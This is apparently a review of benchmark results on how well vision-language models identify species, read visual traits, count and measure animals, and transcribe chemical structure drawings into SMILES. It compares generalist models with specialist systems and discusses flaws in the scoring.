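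The aardvark, *Orycteropus afer*, has no close living relatives and looks unlike any other animal. The models still recognised it only 17.1% of the time, and their wrong answers were scattered across unrelated animals. They seem to barely know the animal. Their accuracy was even lower for the mule deer, but their answers for the deer were much closer to correct, so comparing accuracy alone would give the false impression that they know the aardvark better. Examining the tail more closely might help them identify the deer, but closer inspection would do little for an animal whose appearance they never learned.

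Across all species, accuracy rose from 37–44% at the species level to 77–80% at the order level. These figures are much higher than Bio-VQA's, mainly because the test covers 96 species rather than thousands and the models often received the list of species.

Models were also less accurate on poorer images. On clear photographs with the list of names, the largest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, chose the right species 56.5% of the time, but on camera-trap images only 34.2%. BioCLIP, the predecessor of BioCLIP-2, fell from 89.0% to 71.0%. Accuracy dropped by similar amounts at the species, genus and family levels, which suggests that darkness, blur and partial views make the whole animal hard to recognise, not just the fine differences between relatives.

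BioCLIP has only 300 million parameters, so its lead over a model with 8 billion is good evidence that small size does not explain why the VLMs do worse. Part of the lead comes from how the models were run and scored. Zhou and colleagues ran the VLMs in a compressed form that saves memory and may reduce accuracy, but ran BioCLIP uncompressed. BioCLIP also always returns a name, whereas Qwen3-VL-2B gave no usable answer to 48.7% of the multiple-choice questions about camera-trap images. The scoring counts these as errors, although they are not misidentifications. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, that rate was at most 3%, so the comparison with the largest model is the fairest.

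### Names of species that do not exist

When the small models had to write a scientific name without a list, some of the names belonged to no known species. Zhou and colleagues checked the replies against the taxonomic database of the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF). In one of their two image sets, 90.0% of the 1,949 names they classified were real species, but the wrong ones. Another 6.3% combined a real genus with a second word that no species in that genus has, and 3.3% had an invented genus. Invented names made up 9.6% of the classified names in this set and 5.9% in the other. Zhou and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of all responses, but none of their three classes covers correct answers, so the percentages probably refer to wrong answers only.

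Such errors can arise because a language model produces a name piece by piece, and many second words, such as *americanus* or *vulgaris*, occur in several genera. After writing a genus, the model can add a word that sounds right but belongs to a different organism. A specialist model that picks from a list of names cannot make this mistake. Some of the names may also be misspellings of real ones.

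Gemma3 invented names three to eight times as often as the Qwen3-VL models, and larger Qwen3-VL models did so less often than smaller ones. The four models ranked in the same order on both sets of images, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. An invented name is in one respect less harmful than the name of the wrong real species, because a database search will show that it doesn't exist. Nine out of ten wrong names belong to real species, so this check doesn't catch them.

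### Why larger models gain mostly at coarse ranks

In Bio-VQA, the larger version of a model often improved more at identifying class than species. The 38-billion-parameter InternVL3 scored 18.7 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version for class, but only 6.5 points higher for scientific names. InternVL3.5 gained 10.5 points for class and 5.0 for scientific names. Rayeed and colleagues explain that extra parameters help a model with categories it already partly knows, but rare species appear too seldom in training data for any model to learn them.

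Every photograph of a frog, whatever the species, can teach a model what an amphibian looks like. A rare treefrog may appear in only a few photographs, and their captions may say only "frog". A larger model can learn more from the many examples of amphibians, but it cannot learn which name goes with a species' appearance if the training data do not connect the two.

To test this, Rayeed and colleagues sorted the questions into three tiers by how many photographs of the organism TreeOfLife-200M holds. Accuracy over all ranks was 49.7% for the most photographed third, 34.2% for the middle third and 19.0% for the least photographed, and every model showed the same order. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the counts describe TreeOfLife-200M rather than the VLMs' own training data, and rarely photographed organisms may also be harder to tell apart. Yu and colleagues found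 that LLaVA's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about species also varied among birds, from nearly 90% for some to about 30% for others.

Only two of the four model families improved mostly at class level as they grew. Rayeed and colleagues note one exception, Qwen3-VL, which fell from 68.0% to 61.5% at class level between its 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions, while its score for scientific names rose from 20.2% to 24.4%. Qwen2.5-VL is another exception in their results, gaining 4.7 points at class level and 6.3 points for scientific names when it grew from 3 to 7 billion parameters. The larger InternVL models also have a vision encoder about 20 times the size of the smaller ones', so their gains may come partly from better vision and not only from a larger language model.

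The larger InternVL3 model scored 18.9% on scientific names, up from 12.4% for the smaller one, and 68.3% on class, up from 49.7%. The gain in percentage points was greater for class. The proportional gain was greater for species, at about half compared with just over a third, although the larger model still got about four out of five species wrong.

### Closed models

Bio-VQA leaves out closed models such as GPT and Gemini, whose developers don't release the weights. Yu and colleagues tested two, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in FG-BMK. Both became less accurate as the categories became finer and struggled to tell closely related species apart.

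In March 2026, Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues published a harder test, *RealBirdID*, using photographs from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers identify organisms together. They first looked for birds that the volunteers could place in a genus but not in a species. They then collected 31,885 identifiable photographs of 3,442 species in those genera and asked each model to name the species.

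Gemini 2.5 Pro named the species correctly 12.7% of the time and the genus 52.8% of the time. GPT-5 scored 10.4% for species and 45.6% for genus, and BioCLIP scored 17.0% and 57.0%. Lawrence and colleagues left out the stronger BioCLIP-2 because its training data contain 57% of the test photographs.

These scores are low partly because the test is hard. Volunteers had already failed at least once on each genus, and the average genus contains about 14 species. The genus of crows and ravens has 53. The models also were not given the location of the photographs, which people identifying birds normally know and which rules out most of the world's species. When Lawrence and colleagues limited the candidates to species likely to occur at the location, the models' average combined score for species and genus rose from 57.2 to 88.1. However, the shortened lists nearly always contained only species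 of the right genus, so any choice from them got the genus right, which accounts for much of the gain.

Weak models mostly get the genus wrong as well as the species, while confusion between close relatives makes up a large share of stronger models' errors. By the same estimate as for Bio-VQA, InternVL3-8B had the right genus in about 15% of its species errors on this test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 36%, GPT-5 in 39% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 46%.

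Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the clearest example of how much the choice of test matters. Across several tests, its ability to name species appeared anywhere from competent to very poor, depending on the question and the birds.

| Test | Species covered | Task | Qwen2.5-VL-7B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 200 birds | Choose among species of one genus | 74.0% |
| Rayeed and colleagues, bird questions | The same 200 birds | Write the scientific name | 52.2% |
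| Rayeed and colleagues, naming questions | 3,403 species from ten groups | Write the scientific name | 26.9% |
| Lawrence and colleagues | 3,442 birds from difficult genera | Name the species | 6.7% |

Models should decline to name a species in some photographs. Lawrence and colleagues kept 3,253 pictures in which the view was blocked, the quality was poor or the bird could only be identified by its song. Qwen2.5-VL declined on about 15% of these when the prompt simply asked for the species, and on 67% when the prompt told it to refuse if unsure. Gemma 3 almost never declined, regardless of the wording. Models that declined usually gave image quality as the reason, and almost never the need to hear the bird. A confident answer therefore doesn't show that the photograph contains enough information to identify the species.

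Newer closed models can name some birds. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on eleven everyday tasks in the second half of August 2026. Naming birds was one of the two tasks on which the models did best. But the bird task has only ten pictures from the internet, far too few to measure how often a model confuses closely related species. None of these tests includes a model released after August 2026, so they do not measure how well the strongest models of late 2026 distinguish a mule deer from a white-tailed deer.

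## Seeing traits, counts, lengths and left from right

Perceptual detail here means anything a viewer can check in an image without knowing a specialist name: the colour of a part, the number of objects, a length, which side something is on, or a connection between two points. Someone who has never heard of a mule deer can still describe its tail, count the animals in a herd or say which way one of them is facing. If a model gets such questions wrong, the main reason cannot be that it lacks the species names.

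The 18 open-weight models that struggled with species names in Bio-VQA also answered questions of this kind about birds, beetles and other animals.

### Bird traits and body parts

Rayeed and colleagues used 11,788 bird photographs for which annotators had recorded visible traits, such as a brown wing. They turned these records into multiple-choice questions, such as "What is the bill color of this bird?" The wrong options are traits of other birds that the photographed bird lacks. In another set of questions, the model must identify the body part under a marker drawn on the picture, such as a yellow dot. Decoy markers share either its colour or its shape, so the model has to use both to find the right marker.

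| Question | Random guess | Average of 18 VLMs | Best VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, pattern or size of a named part | 17–33% | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| Body part under a marker | about 20% | 43.8% | 65.4% |
| Which eyes, legs or wings are visible (left, right, both or none) | 25% | 41.5% | 71.1% |
| Which of three named parts are visible | 20% | 25.7% | 41.5% |

The models differed much less in reading traits than in naming birds. Even the weakest model got 45.3% of the trait questions right, whereas scores for writing the same birds' scientific names ranged from 2.1% to 52.2%. Yu and colleagues also asked about size, colour, length, shape and pattern, and likewise found that models are relatively better at perceiving appearance than at reasoning about fine-grained categories.

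A model can answer a question about a trait correctly without using the part of the image that shows it. For example, a model that recognises a cardinal from its outline can answer that the wing is red because it has learned that cardinals are red. Some answers that count as wrong, however, are close to right. Three people rated a sample of 306 answers from 0 to 1, and the 204 that were wrong under exact matching still averaged about 0.3. The raters also found four photographs in which a part was visible although the answer key said it was not.

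A model can be good at identifying a bird's body parts but poor at naming its species. Molmo2-8B identified 65.4% of the marked body parts, more than any other model, but wrote the correct scientific name for only 5.5% of the birds. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model of similar size, identified 43.2% of the parts and correctly named 52.2% of the birds. Molmo2-8B uses the same language model as Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which identified 47.1% and 37.6% of the parts, so its advantage must come from its vision encoder or its training. It is the only one of the 18 models whose developers explicitly trained it to point at things in images.

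### Left and right

To test left and right separately, Rayeed and colleagues selected the questions on which a model named the correct body part and checked whether it also gave the correct side. Seventeen of the 18 models scored at or below chance, nine of them significantly below. Random choice would produce mirror-image answers, such as "left wing" for the right wing, 20% of the time. The models' share ranged from 21.8% to 54.0% and was higher for stronger models.

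A model that could not tell the sides apart would score close to chance, so scores well below chance suggest that the model detects a difference between the sides but attaches the wrong word to it. Ambiguous wording in the questions may be the cause. When a bird faces the camera, its left wing is on the right of the picture, and the prompts do not specify whether "left" means the bird's left or the viewer's. If the answer key uses the bird's left and the model uses the viewer's, the model will give the wrong side for such a bird every time it distinguishes the sides correctly. This would explain why stronger models make more mirror errors. Molmo2-8B, the one exception, gave the correct side 68.9% of the time. Its training in pointing may have taught it the convention that the answer key uses.

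A task with trays of pinned beetles avoids this ambiguity. The beetles lie flat, and the model has to choose which of four directions, such as "top-right", describes where one boxed beetle is relative to another. The average score was 25.9%, about the same as guessing, so most of the models have trouble with direction even when the words are clear. Some models scored well above the average. Qwen3-VL-32B was right 55.0% of the time, and 89.5% of its answers were within 45 degrees of the correct direction. Some errors may also come from looking at the wrong box, because each picture contains empty and irrelevant boxes as decoys.

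### Counting animals

The counting photographs include aerial views of wildlife, crowded beehives, trays of beetles and fish in ponds. No model gave the exact number in more than about 24% of cases. Always answering with the most common number would be right 8.9% of the time.

Exact scoring is harsh for a hive with 180 bees, so Rayeed and colleagues also give credit for near misses:

score = 1 − |answer − true number| / true number

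Scores below zero count as zero. An answer of 12 for 10 animals scores 0.8, and an answer of 20 scores 0. The models averaged 0.695, compared with 0.501 for giving the same answer every time. A typical answer was therefore off by about 30%, which may be accurate enough for a rough estimate of a herd's size but not for a census.

Even with only 2 to 10 animals in a single photograph, Qwen3-VL-32B counted them exactly just 41.7% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the same range of everyday objects in a test called CountBench. Rayeed and colleagues conclude that general visual abilities do not carry over to living things, though they acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. The two sets of images are not equally hard. They describe tests of everyday objects as using sparse scenes and offering five options, while Bio-VQA requires the model to supply the number for dense scenes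 where similar-looking animals hide one another, and to include animals cut off by the edge of the picture.

Guessing among the five options explains little of the gap. Correcting for it lowers 94.9% to 93.6%, still more than twice the score for animals. Crowding, overlap and small size could account for much of the rest, and none of these is specific to biology. To show that animals themselves are the problem, researchers would need to test models on equally crowded pictures of objects such as coins or bolts.

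Bio-VQA isolated part of the cause by comparing a single photograph that filled the canvas with two photographs side by side on a canvas of the same size, where each animal covered about half the area. All 18 models counted less accurately with two photographs, losing 0.064 points on average. If the models had been counting animals in the wrong photograph, two photographs from the same collection should have caused more errors than two from different collections, but they did not. Animals are therefore harder to count when they appear smaller, although the loss is modest compared with the gap between animals and everyday objects.

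### Measuring beetles

The beetle photographs include a 1 cm scale bar. Rayeed and colleagues drew a blue line on the bar and a red line along the length or width of a beetle's wing covers, then asked models for the length of the red line. The prompt included the method, which was to divide the red line's length by the blue line's. The task requires comparing two lines but no knowledge of beetles.

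An answer counted as correct if it was within 20% of the true size. Giving the same length and the same width for every beetle would score 41.0%. Only three of the 18 models scored higher: Qwen3-VL-32B (62.2%), Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B (52.8%) and InternVL3.5-38B (50.3%). The other 15 scored lower, and Rayeed and colleagues conclude that they recall a typical size instead of measuring.

The supplementary results contradict this for several models. A model that recalled one size would give the same answer for large and small beetles, so its answers would not correlate with the true sizes. The table shows how well six models ranked the beetles by size, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no correlation with the true order. The last column removes each model's average error for length and for width.

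| Model | Rank correlation with true size | Within 20% | Within 20% after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.86 | 62.2% | 61.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.75 | 38.5% | 51.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.70 | 26.3% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 30.3% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.08 | 19.4% | 30.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | −0.02 | 21.7% | 32.6% |

InternVL3.5-8B ranked the beetles by size fairly well but put them on the wrong scale. Correcting the scale requires the true sizes, so it would not help a user who does not know them, but it does show that the model took size information from the picture. The recall explanation fits only models such as the last two. The models also had to reply with a single number and no working. They might do better if they could write down the steps a person would take, measuring each line and then dividing.

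Failure to see fine detail does not explain every error either. The models also had to read the twelve-character code on labels from the same beetle collection. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 90.4% of the codes perfectly, although it could barely rank the beetles by size. InternVL3-38B, the best of the 18 models at counting, read only 10.5% perfectly. Across all models, scores on the spatial tasks correlated much more strongly with one another than with scores on reading the code.

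The format of the answer can make a model look worse than it is. When asked to draw a box around an animal, 12 of the 18 models did worse than a single fixed box used for every image. Molmo2-8B, the best model at identifying marked body parts, came second to last because it mostly repeated the example box from the prompt. InternVL3-38B scored 0.147 or 0.829, depending on which coordinate system the scoring program assumed. Rayeed and colleagues tried several coordinate systems for each model and kept the best result, but a tester who tried only one might wrongly conclude that a model had failed to find the animal.

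### Recognising an individual animal

Biologists track individual zebras, leopards and whale sharks by their markings, which differ from animal to animal. Bio-VQA tests whether models can tell if two photographs placed side by side show the same individual. Half of the pairs show the same animal.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure here, because a model that always answers yes is right half the time. Rayeed and colleagues therefore use a measure from the psychology of perception called d′ (d-prime):

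d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model answers yes when the animals are the same, and the false-alarm rate is how often it answers yes when they are different. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that always says yes has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ is 0.

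Suppose one model answers yes to 69% of the matching pairs and 31% of the others, while a second answers yes to 95% and 75%. The first is right 69% of the time and the second only 60%. Both have a d′ of about 1, because they distinguish the pairs equally well and differ only in how readily they say yes. Nearly all the models in Bio-VQA tended to say yes, like the second model.

The test has three levels of difficulty, based on the similarity of the photographs as measured by DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without captions. In the easy pairs, photographs of the same animal look alike, often because the photographer took them seconds apart, and different animals look very different. The random pairs are chosen without regard to appearance. In the hard pairs, the two different animals look as similar as possible, while the two photographs of the same animal look as different as possible.

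| Model | Easy | Random | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.46 | 0.70 | −0.60 |
| InternVL3-8B | 2.06 | 0.68 | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.29 | 0.66 | −0.76 |
| Molmo2-8B | 1.82 | 0.49 | −0.41 |

On random pairs, the best d′ was 0.70, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 64%. On hard pairs, 17 of the 18 models had a negative d′, meaning they answered yes more often when the animals were different than when they were the same. The other model always answered yes.

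A model that guessed would have a d′ close to 0. A clearly negative d′ requires a cue that points to the wrong answer, and in the hard pairs, overall resemblance is such a cue. A model that relied on the markings would still have a positive d′, because two zebras have different stripes even when they share the same pose, lighting and background. For the models in the table, d′ was about as far below 0 on the hard pairs as it was above 0 on the random ones, as one would expect if they applied the rule "similar pictures show the same animal" to both.

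MegaDescriptor, a model for identifying individual animals, failed the same way on misleading resemblances despite its specialist training. On Grevy's zebras, its d′ was 2.06 for easy pairs, 0.73 for random pairs and −0.97 for hard ones. It has no language model and only measures the similarity between two images, so a misunderstood question cannot explain its failure.

The hard pairs are an extreme case, and Rayeed and colleagues did not test people on them. In some photographs the markings may be too unclear for anyone to compare, leaving only overall resemblance as a cue. Models with encoders similar to DINOv2 may also find these pairs unusually difficult, because they were selected using DINOv2. The negative scores therefore show that resemblance outweighed the markings in these pairs, but do not prove that the models never use markings.

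### Simple shapes and chemical bonds

Results from open-weight models with at most 38 billion parameters are weak evidence about the best closed models, which have improved quickly on basic visual tasks. *Vision Language Models Are Blind*, a 2024 paper by Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on seven tasks with simple shapes, such as judging whether two circles overlapped or counting how many times two lines crossed. The four models, all now long out of date, averaged about 58%.

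*El Agente Estructural* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an AI agent that edits molecules in three dimensions, tested much newer models on a related problem. The models received computer-generated pictures of a molecule, with every atom labelled by number and chemical symbol, and had to name all the atoms bonded to one target atom. They could rotate the molecule and zoom in, but could not use software that calculates bonds from the distances between atoms. The test covered 300 molecules of widely varying size.

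Accuracy fell substantially as the molecules grew for most of the six models (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). In a picture of a larger molecule, more atoms overlap, and two that look adjacent may lie at different depths. Zooming in does not separate atoms that lie behind one another, so the model also has to choose a useful angle. The question itself is no more complicated for a larger molecule, because a carbon atom in an ordinary organic molecule of any size has at most four neighbours.

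GPT-5.4 was the exception, with 90–98% accuracy at every size. Choi and colleagues consider its large improvement over GPT-5.2 strong evidence that the weakness is not inherent in reading molecules from images. But the result can't be compared directly with Bio-VQA's scores, because Bio-VQA allowed one look and no written reasoning. Here, the OpenAI models ran with a high reasoning setting, and all six models could inspect a molecule from several angles.

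Finding the neighbours of one atom is also much easier than reading a whole molecule. A model that found each atom's neighbours correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 40 atoms of a medium-sized molecule right only about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13).

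## Turning a molecule drawing into exact notation

In optical chemical structure recognition (OCSR), a model must find every atom and bond in a drawing and then write the whole structure as SMILES. Naming one atom's neighbours, which GPT-5.4 did correctly 90–98% of the time, is a small part of this task.

### From lines and letters to SMILES

The painkiller paracetamol is a short example. Chemists draw it as a hexagon, which stands for a ring of six carbon atoms, with the letters OH at one corner. From the opposite corner runs a short chain that includes the letters NH and O. Turning this drawing into text takes five steps:

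1. Find the atoms. Leaving out hydrogen, there are 11, and eight of them are carbons that appear only as corners or the ends of lines.
2. Read the labels. The letters OH, NH and O mark the other three atoms.
3. Trace the bonds. There are 11, four of them double, and the reader has to see where each one starts and ends.
4. Assemble the graph, which is a list of the atoms and of the pairs that share a bond.
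5. Write the graph as SMILES: CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1.

In this string, the lower-case letters are the carbons of the ring, and the digit 1 follows each of the two atoms that join to close it. These two atoms are next to each other in the drawing but nine characters apart in the text. *MolGrapher* (2023), which describes one of the specialist systems, criticises SMILES for not representing a molecule's geometry and neighbourhoods in a natural way. A model that writes SMILES straight from the picture has to keep track of which rings and branches are still open.

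If the model writes the "(O)" in paracetamol one ring atom too late, it produces CC(=O)Nc1cccc(O)c1. This string is valid and just as long, but it stands for metacetamol, which has the same atoms connected differently, as with ethanol (CCO) and dimethyl ether (COC). If the model forgets a closing parenthesis, the string stands for no molecule at all. *MolSight* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single wrong character can ruin a whole string in this way. Software detects an invalid string at once, but metacetamol in place of paracetamol looks like a normal answer.

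### How small errors add up

Many drug-like molecules are much larger than paracetamol. Suppose a molecule has 35 atoms and 38 bonds, and a system reads each of them correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole molecule right is

0.99^(35 + 38) = 0.99^73 ≈ 0.48

So a system that reads each part with 99% accuracy gets more than half of such molecules wrong. At 98% per part, it would read 23% of them correctly, and at 99.9% it would read 93% correctly.

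Independence is only an approximation, because errors tend to occur together. A blurred scan affects every label on the page, and a system that misses an atom also misses its bonds. Fan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OCSU*, express this dependence in a formula for systems that find the atoms first:

p(structure | image) = p(atoms | image) × p(bonds | atoms, image)

The last factor depends on the atoms already found. Fan and colleagues also consider atoms harder to predict than bonds, which usually come in only seven types, so using 99% for both is a simplification. Chemical rules can reduce errors. For example, a carbon atom with five bonds is a sign of a mistake.

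The share of molecules that are entirely correct depends on how strongly the errors cluster. With an average accuracy of 99% per part, only 27% of molecules would be entirely correct if no molecule contained more than one error, but 99% would be if all the errors fell on the same 1% of molecules. The 48% figure lies between these extremes, and a real system with clustered errors should do somewhat better than that.

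### How specialist systems read a drawing

The oldest OCSR programs, such as OSRA and MolVec, follow hand-written rules. They clean up the image, thin each stroke to a fine line and convert the lines into vectors. A separate text reader recognises the letters, and further rules combine the lines and letters into a molecule. These programs handle unfamiliar drawing styles poorly, and even slight disturbances in the image can greatly reduce their accuracy.

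Image-to-string systems replace the rules with a neural network. An encoder turns the picture into features, and a decoder uses them to write the SMILES string piece by piece. DECIMER works this way, with no separate step for finding atoms or bonds, so all five steps happen inside the network.

Image-to-graph systems separate recognizing atoms and bonds from writing the notation. *MolScribe* (Qian, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a model that predicts each atom together with its position in the picture, then decides for every pair of atoms whether they share a bond, and of what kind. A molecule of 35 atoms has 595 such pairs. Ordinary chemistry software assembles the result and writes the SMILES string, so the network does not have to get the ring digits and parentheses right. A chemist can also compare the predicted atoms with the drawing one by one. However, a wrong atom or bond early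 on carries over into the final molecule.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared these designs with their own system, MolSight, which writes SMILES but also learns to predict bonds and atom positions. The table shows how often each system produced the exact structure from patent drawings.

| System | Design | US patents (USPTO) | Japanese patents (JPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRA | Rules | 83.5% | 50.7% |
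| MolVec | Rules | 88.1% | 66.4% |
| DECIMER | Image to string | 58.4% | 39.3% |
| MolScribe | Image to graph | 88.4% | 57.6% |
| MolSight | Image to string, plus bonds and positions | 92.0% | 66.7% |

The rule-based MolVec matches MolScribe on the US patents and beats it on the Japanese ones, so neural networks are not better on every kind of drawing. DECIMER's answers for the US patents were exactly right only 58.4% of the time, but they had an average Tanimoto similarity of 92.4% to the correct molecules, so many of its wrong answers must have been close to correct.

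Writing the string directly can work well, despite DECIMER's low scores. In *MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph*, Andonian, Rodriques and colleagues (2026) trained a newer system, OCSRGlyph, to write SMILES one character at a time from an image 384 pixels wide. The network has only 94 million parameters, but it got 93.8% of the 5,719 US patent drawings exactly right, the best result among the systems they compared.

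Andonian and colleagues also sorted its 344 errors on drawings with a usable answer key. In 196 cases the atoms were wrong or wrongly connected, in 136 only the handedness or double-bond geometry was wrong, and in 12 the string was invalid. A small network can evidently learn the grammar of SMILES almost perfectly, and its remaining errors are mostly in the molecule's structure.

### How generalist models compare

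A VLM also writes the SMILES string directly, as DECIMER and OCSRGlyph do, but it differs from them mainly in what it has learned. Each pass through OCSRGlyph's training data covered more than two million molecule drawings paired with their SMILES. A generalist model is trained on all kinds of images, and its vocabulary suits ordinary text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose not to build on an existing language model because its vocabulary fits SMILES poorly.

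*Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested specialist models and VLMs on the same images with the same scoring. Without training on molecule drawings, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 1.2% of clean computer-made drawings exactly right, while the specialist DECIMER got 95.8%. On figures from chemistry journals, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 3.0% and MolScribe scored 58.3%, the highest of any released specialist. Even the specialists are therefore far from reliable on journal figures.

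Poor image quality cannot explain a score of 1.2% on clean drawings. The drawings were probably not too small either, because OCSRGlyph manages with 384 pixels. *MolSight* (2026), a paper on a chemistry VLM unrelated to Zhang and Wang's system of the same name, attributes the problem to generalist models' visual features, arguing that they are insufficient for recovering a molecule. Guan and colleagues' results count against this explanation for clean drawings. They trained only the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and left its vision encoder unchanged, and the model then read 95.0% of the clean drawings correctly, so the visual features must already have contained the structure.

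Results from a 7-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about larger ones. On the varied drawings that Yang and colleagues collected for MolRecBench-Wild, two generalist models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scored 30.1% and 19.7%, against 41.1% for the specialist MolScribe. The gap between generalists and specialists is much smaller here, partly because the specialists do worse on these images.

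### Reading whole reactions

Chemists who mine the literature usually want more than single molecules. *RxnExBench* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models can read complete reactions from figures. It contains 266 figures from eight chemistry journals, with 3,565 reactions and 2,361 different molecules. Some figures are screen tables, which list repeated runs of a reaction under varying conditions, such as different solvents. Others are substrate scopes, which show the products that a reaction gives with different starting materials.

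The model receives a figure and has to return every reaction in it, with molecules as SMILES and conditions as text. Under the easiest of three scoring rules, a reaction counts only if all reactants, products and reagents are correct. Sun and colleagues combine the share of the model's reactions that are correct (precision) with the share of the figure's reactions that it found (recall) into one number, the F1 score:

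F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In another version of the test, the models also received the correct SMILES for every molecule drawn in full. The table shows the F1 scores for both versions under the easiest rule.

| Model | From the figure alone | With correct SMILES supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.2% | 42.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 19.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.5% | 36.7% |
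| GLM-5V Turbo | 5.1% | 32.0% |
| Intern-S1 | 2.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.3% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 25.3% |

Three chemists who had not helped build the test averaged 91.3% on a sample of the figures, so the answer key is mostly correct and the figures contain the information needed to answer. Under the strictest scoring rule, which also requires details such as solvent, temperature and reaction time, the chemists scored 81.7%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 8.9%.

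Some of the difficulty comes from scoring whole reactions rather than single molecules. The molecules in the test average about 13 atoms and 13 bonds. If a model read each atom and bond correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would get 77% of the molecules right but only 46% of the reactions with two reactants and one product. A model that scores 23% on reactions could therefore score much higher on single molecules. The comparison of structures is, if anything, slightly lenient, because it accepts any molecule with a Tanimoto similarity of 1, which can include the mirror image of the correct one.

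Wrong structures were the most common problem, involved in 75.5% of the extraction errors across all models and in 84.7% of the faulty reactions from Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that Anthropic has since superseded. One reaction can contain several kinds of error, so better reading of molecules would not necessarily repair most faulty reactions. For Opus 4.6, the structure was the only thing wrong in 27.5% of them.

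The scores with supplied SMILES fit that smaller figure. Opus 4.6 gained 27.5 points, more than any other model and about what we would expect if supplying SMILES fixed only the reactions with no other error. Its low score without them may be partly due to image size. Claude models before version 4.7 shrink large images more than later ones do, which matters when an image is crowded with small molecules. Sun and colleagues did not test this, and their images may not have been large.

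They conclude from the remaining errors that the models are now limited more by reasoning than by reading molecules. The experiment supports this only in part. It supplied SMILES for molecules drawn in full, but many reactants appear only as a template with a variable part, so the model still had to work out their structures and write them down. The experiment also used only a subset of the figures, in which molecules carry labels. The unaided scores listed for that subset are identical to those for all 266 figures, so the gains may have been calculated from two different sets of figures.

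Models also have trouble with the layout of reaction figures. They generally returned the right number of reactions when each row or product stood for one reaction, but when a row contained several, even the best model got the number right for only 60% of the figures, and most models left reactions out. *RxnMiner* (2026) presents an agent for such figures and therefore treats optical chemical structure recognition (OCSR) as one step in a longer procedure that also assigns molecules to reactions.

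### Misreading and miswriting

A model may write a wrong string because it misread the drawing, or because it read the drawing correctly but made a mistake in the notation. It is rarely possible to tell which from the string alone, though an invalid string must contain a notation error.

Models fail in different ways. *PrismaCoder* (2026) reports results for several models that wrote SMILES strings for 128 molecules. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote valid strings for 97% of them, but at most 58% matched the correct molecule, so nearly all its errors were valid strings for the wrong molecule. Gemini 3 Flash wrote valid strings for only 63% and matched at most 54%. More than three quarters of its failures were strings that no chemistry program could read, so a user could catch most of its errors automatically, but almost none of Claude's.

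Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for misreading more directly in *ChemVTS-Bench*. They gave six models 445 questions from Chinese high-school chemistry exams, most of them about structures such as crystals. When the whole question came as an image, visual recognition errors were the most common type for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 75.7% correct, followed by GPT-5 with 66.3%.

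The classification of errors is open to doubt. Another AI model, from the Doubao family, classified them, with instructions to look for phrases such as "in the figure" together with words such as "misidentified". A solution that refers to the figure and then makes a chemistry mistake could easily be classed as a visual error. Huang and colleagues checked 30 cases by hand and agreed with the AI judge on all of them, but a sample that small could miss an error rate of several per cent.

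One part of the same test doesn't rely on the judge's classification. For 95 of the questions, Huang and colleagues could replace the pictures with text and SMILES. This changed whether the answer was right on 9 questions for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26 for GPT-5. The form of the question thus mattered much more for GPT-5, although some of these changes may be ordinary variation between attempts. Exam questions also seldom depend on every atom, so a model can misread part of a molecule and still answer correctly.

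Evidence of miswriting comes from a test without any pictures. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, gave ten language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short questions that each require one basic skill:

| Task, with text only | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predict a property of a compound | about 90% for reasoning models, 76% for others |
| Turn a common name into a systematic name | 44.5–78.8% |
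| Turn a common name into SMILES | 29.4–56.6% |

Producing SMILES was the weakest skill, even though nothing in the task could be misread. Hu and colleagues conclude that SMILES is a major bottleneck for language models in chemistry.

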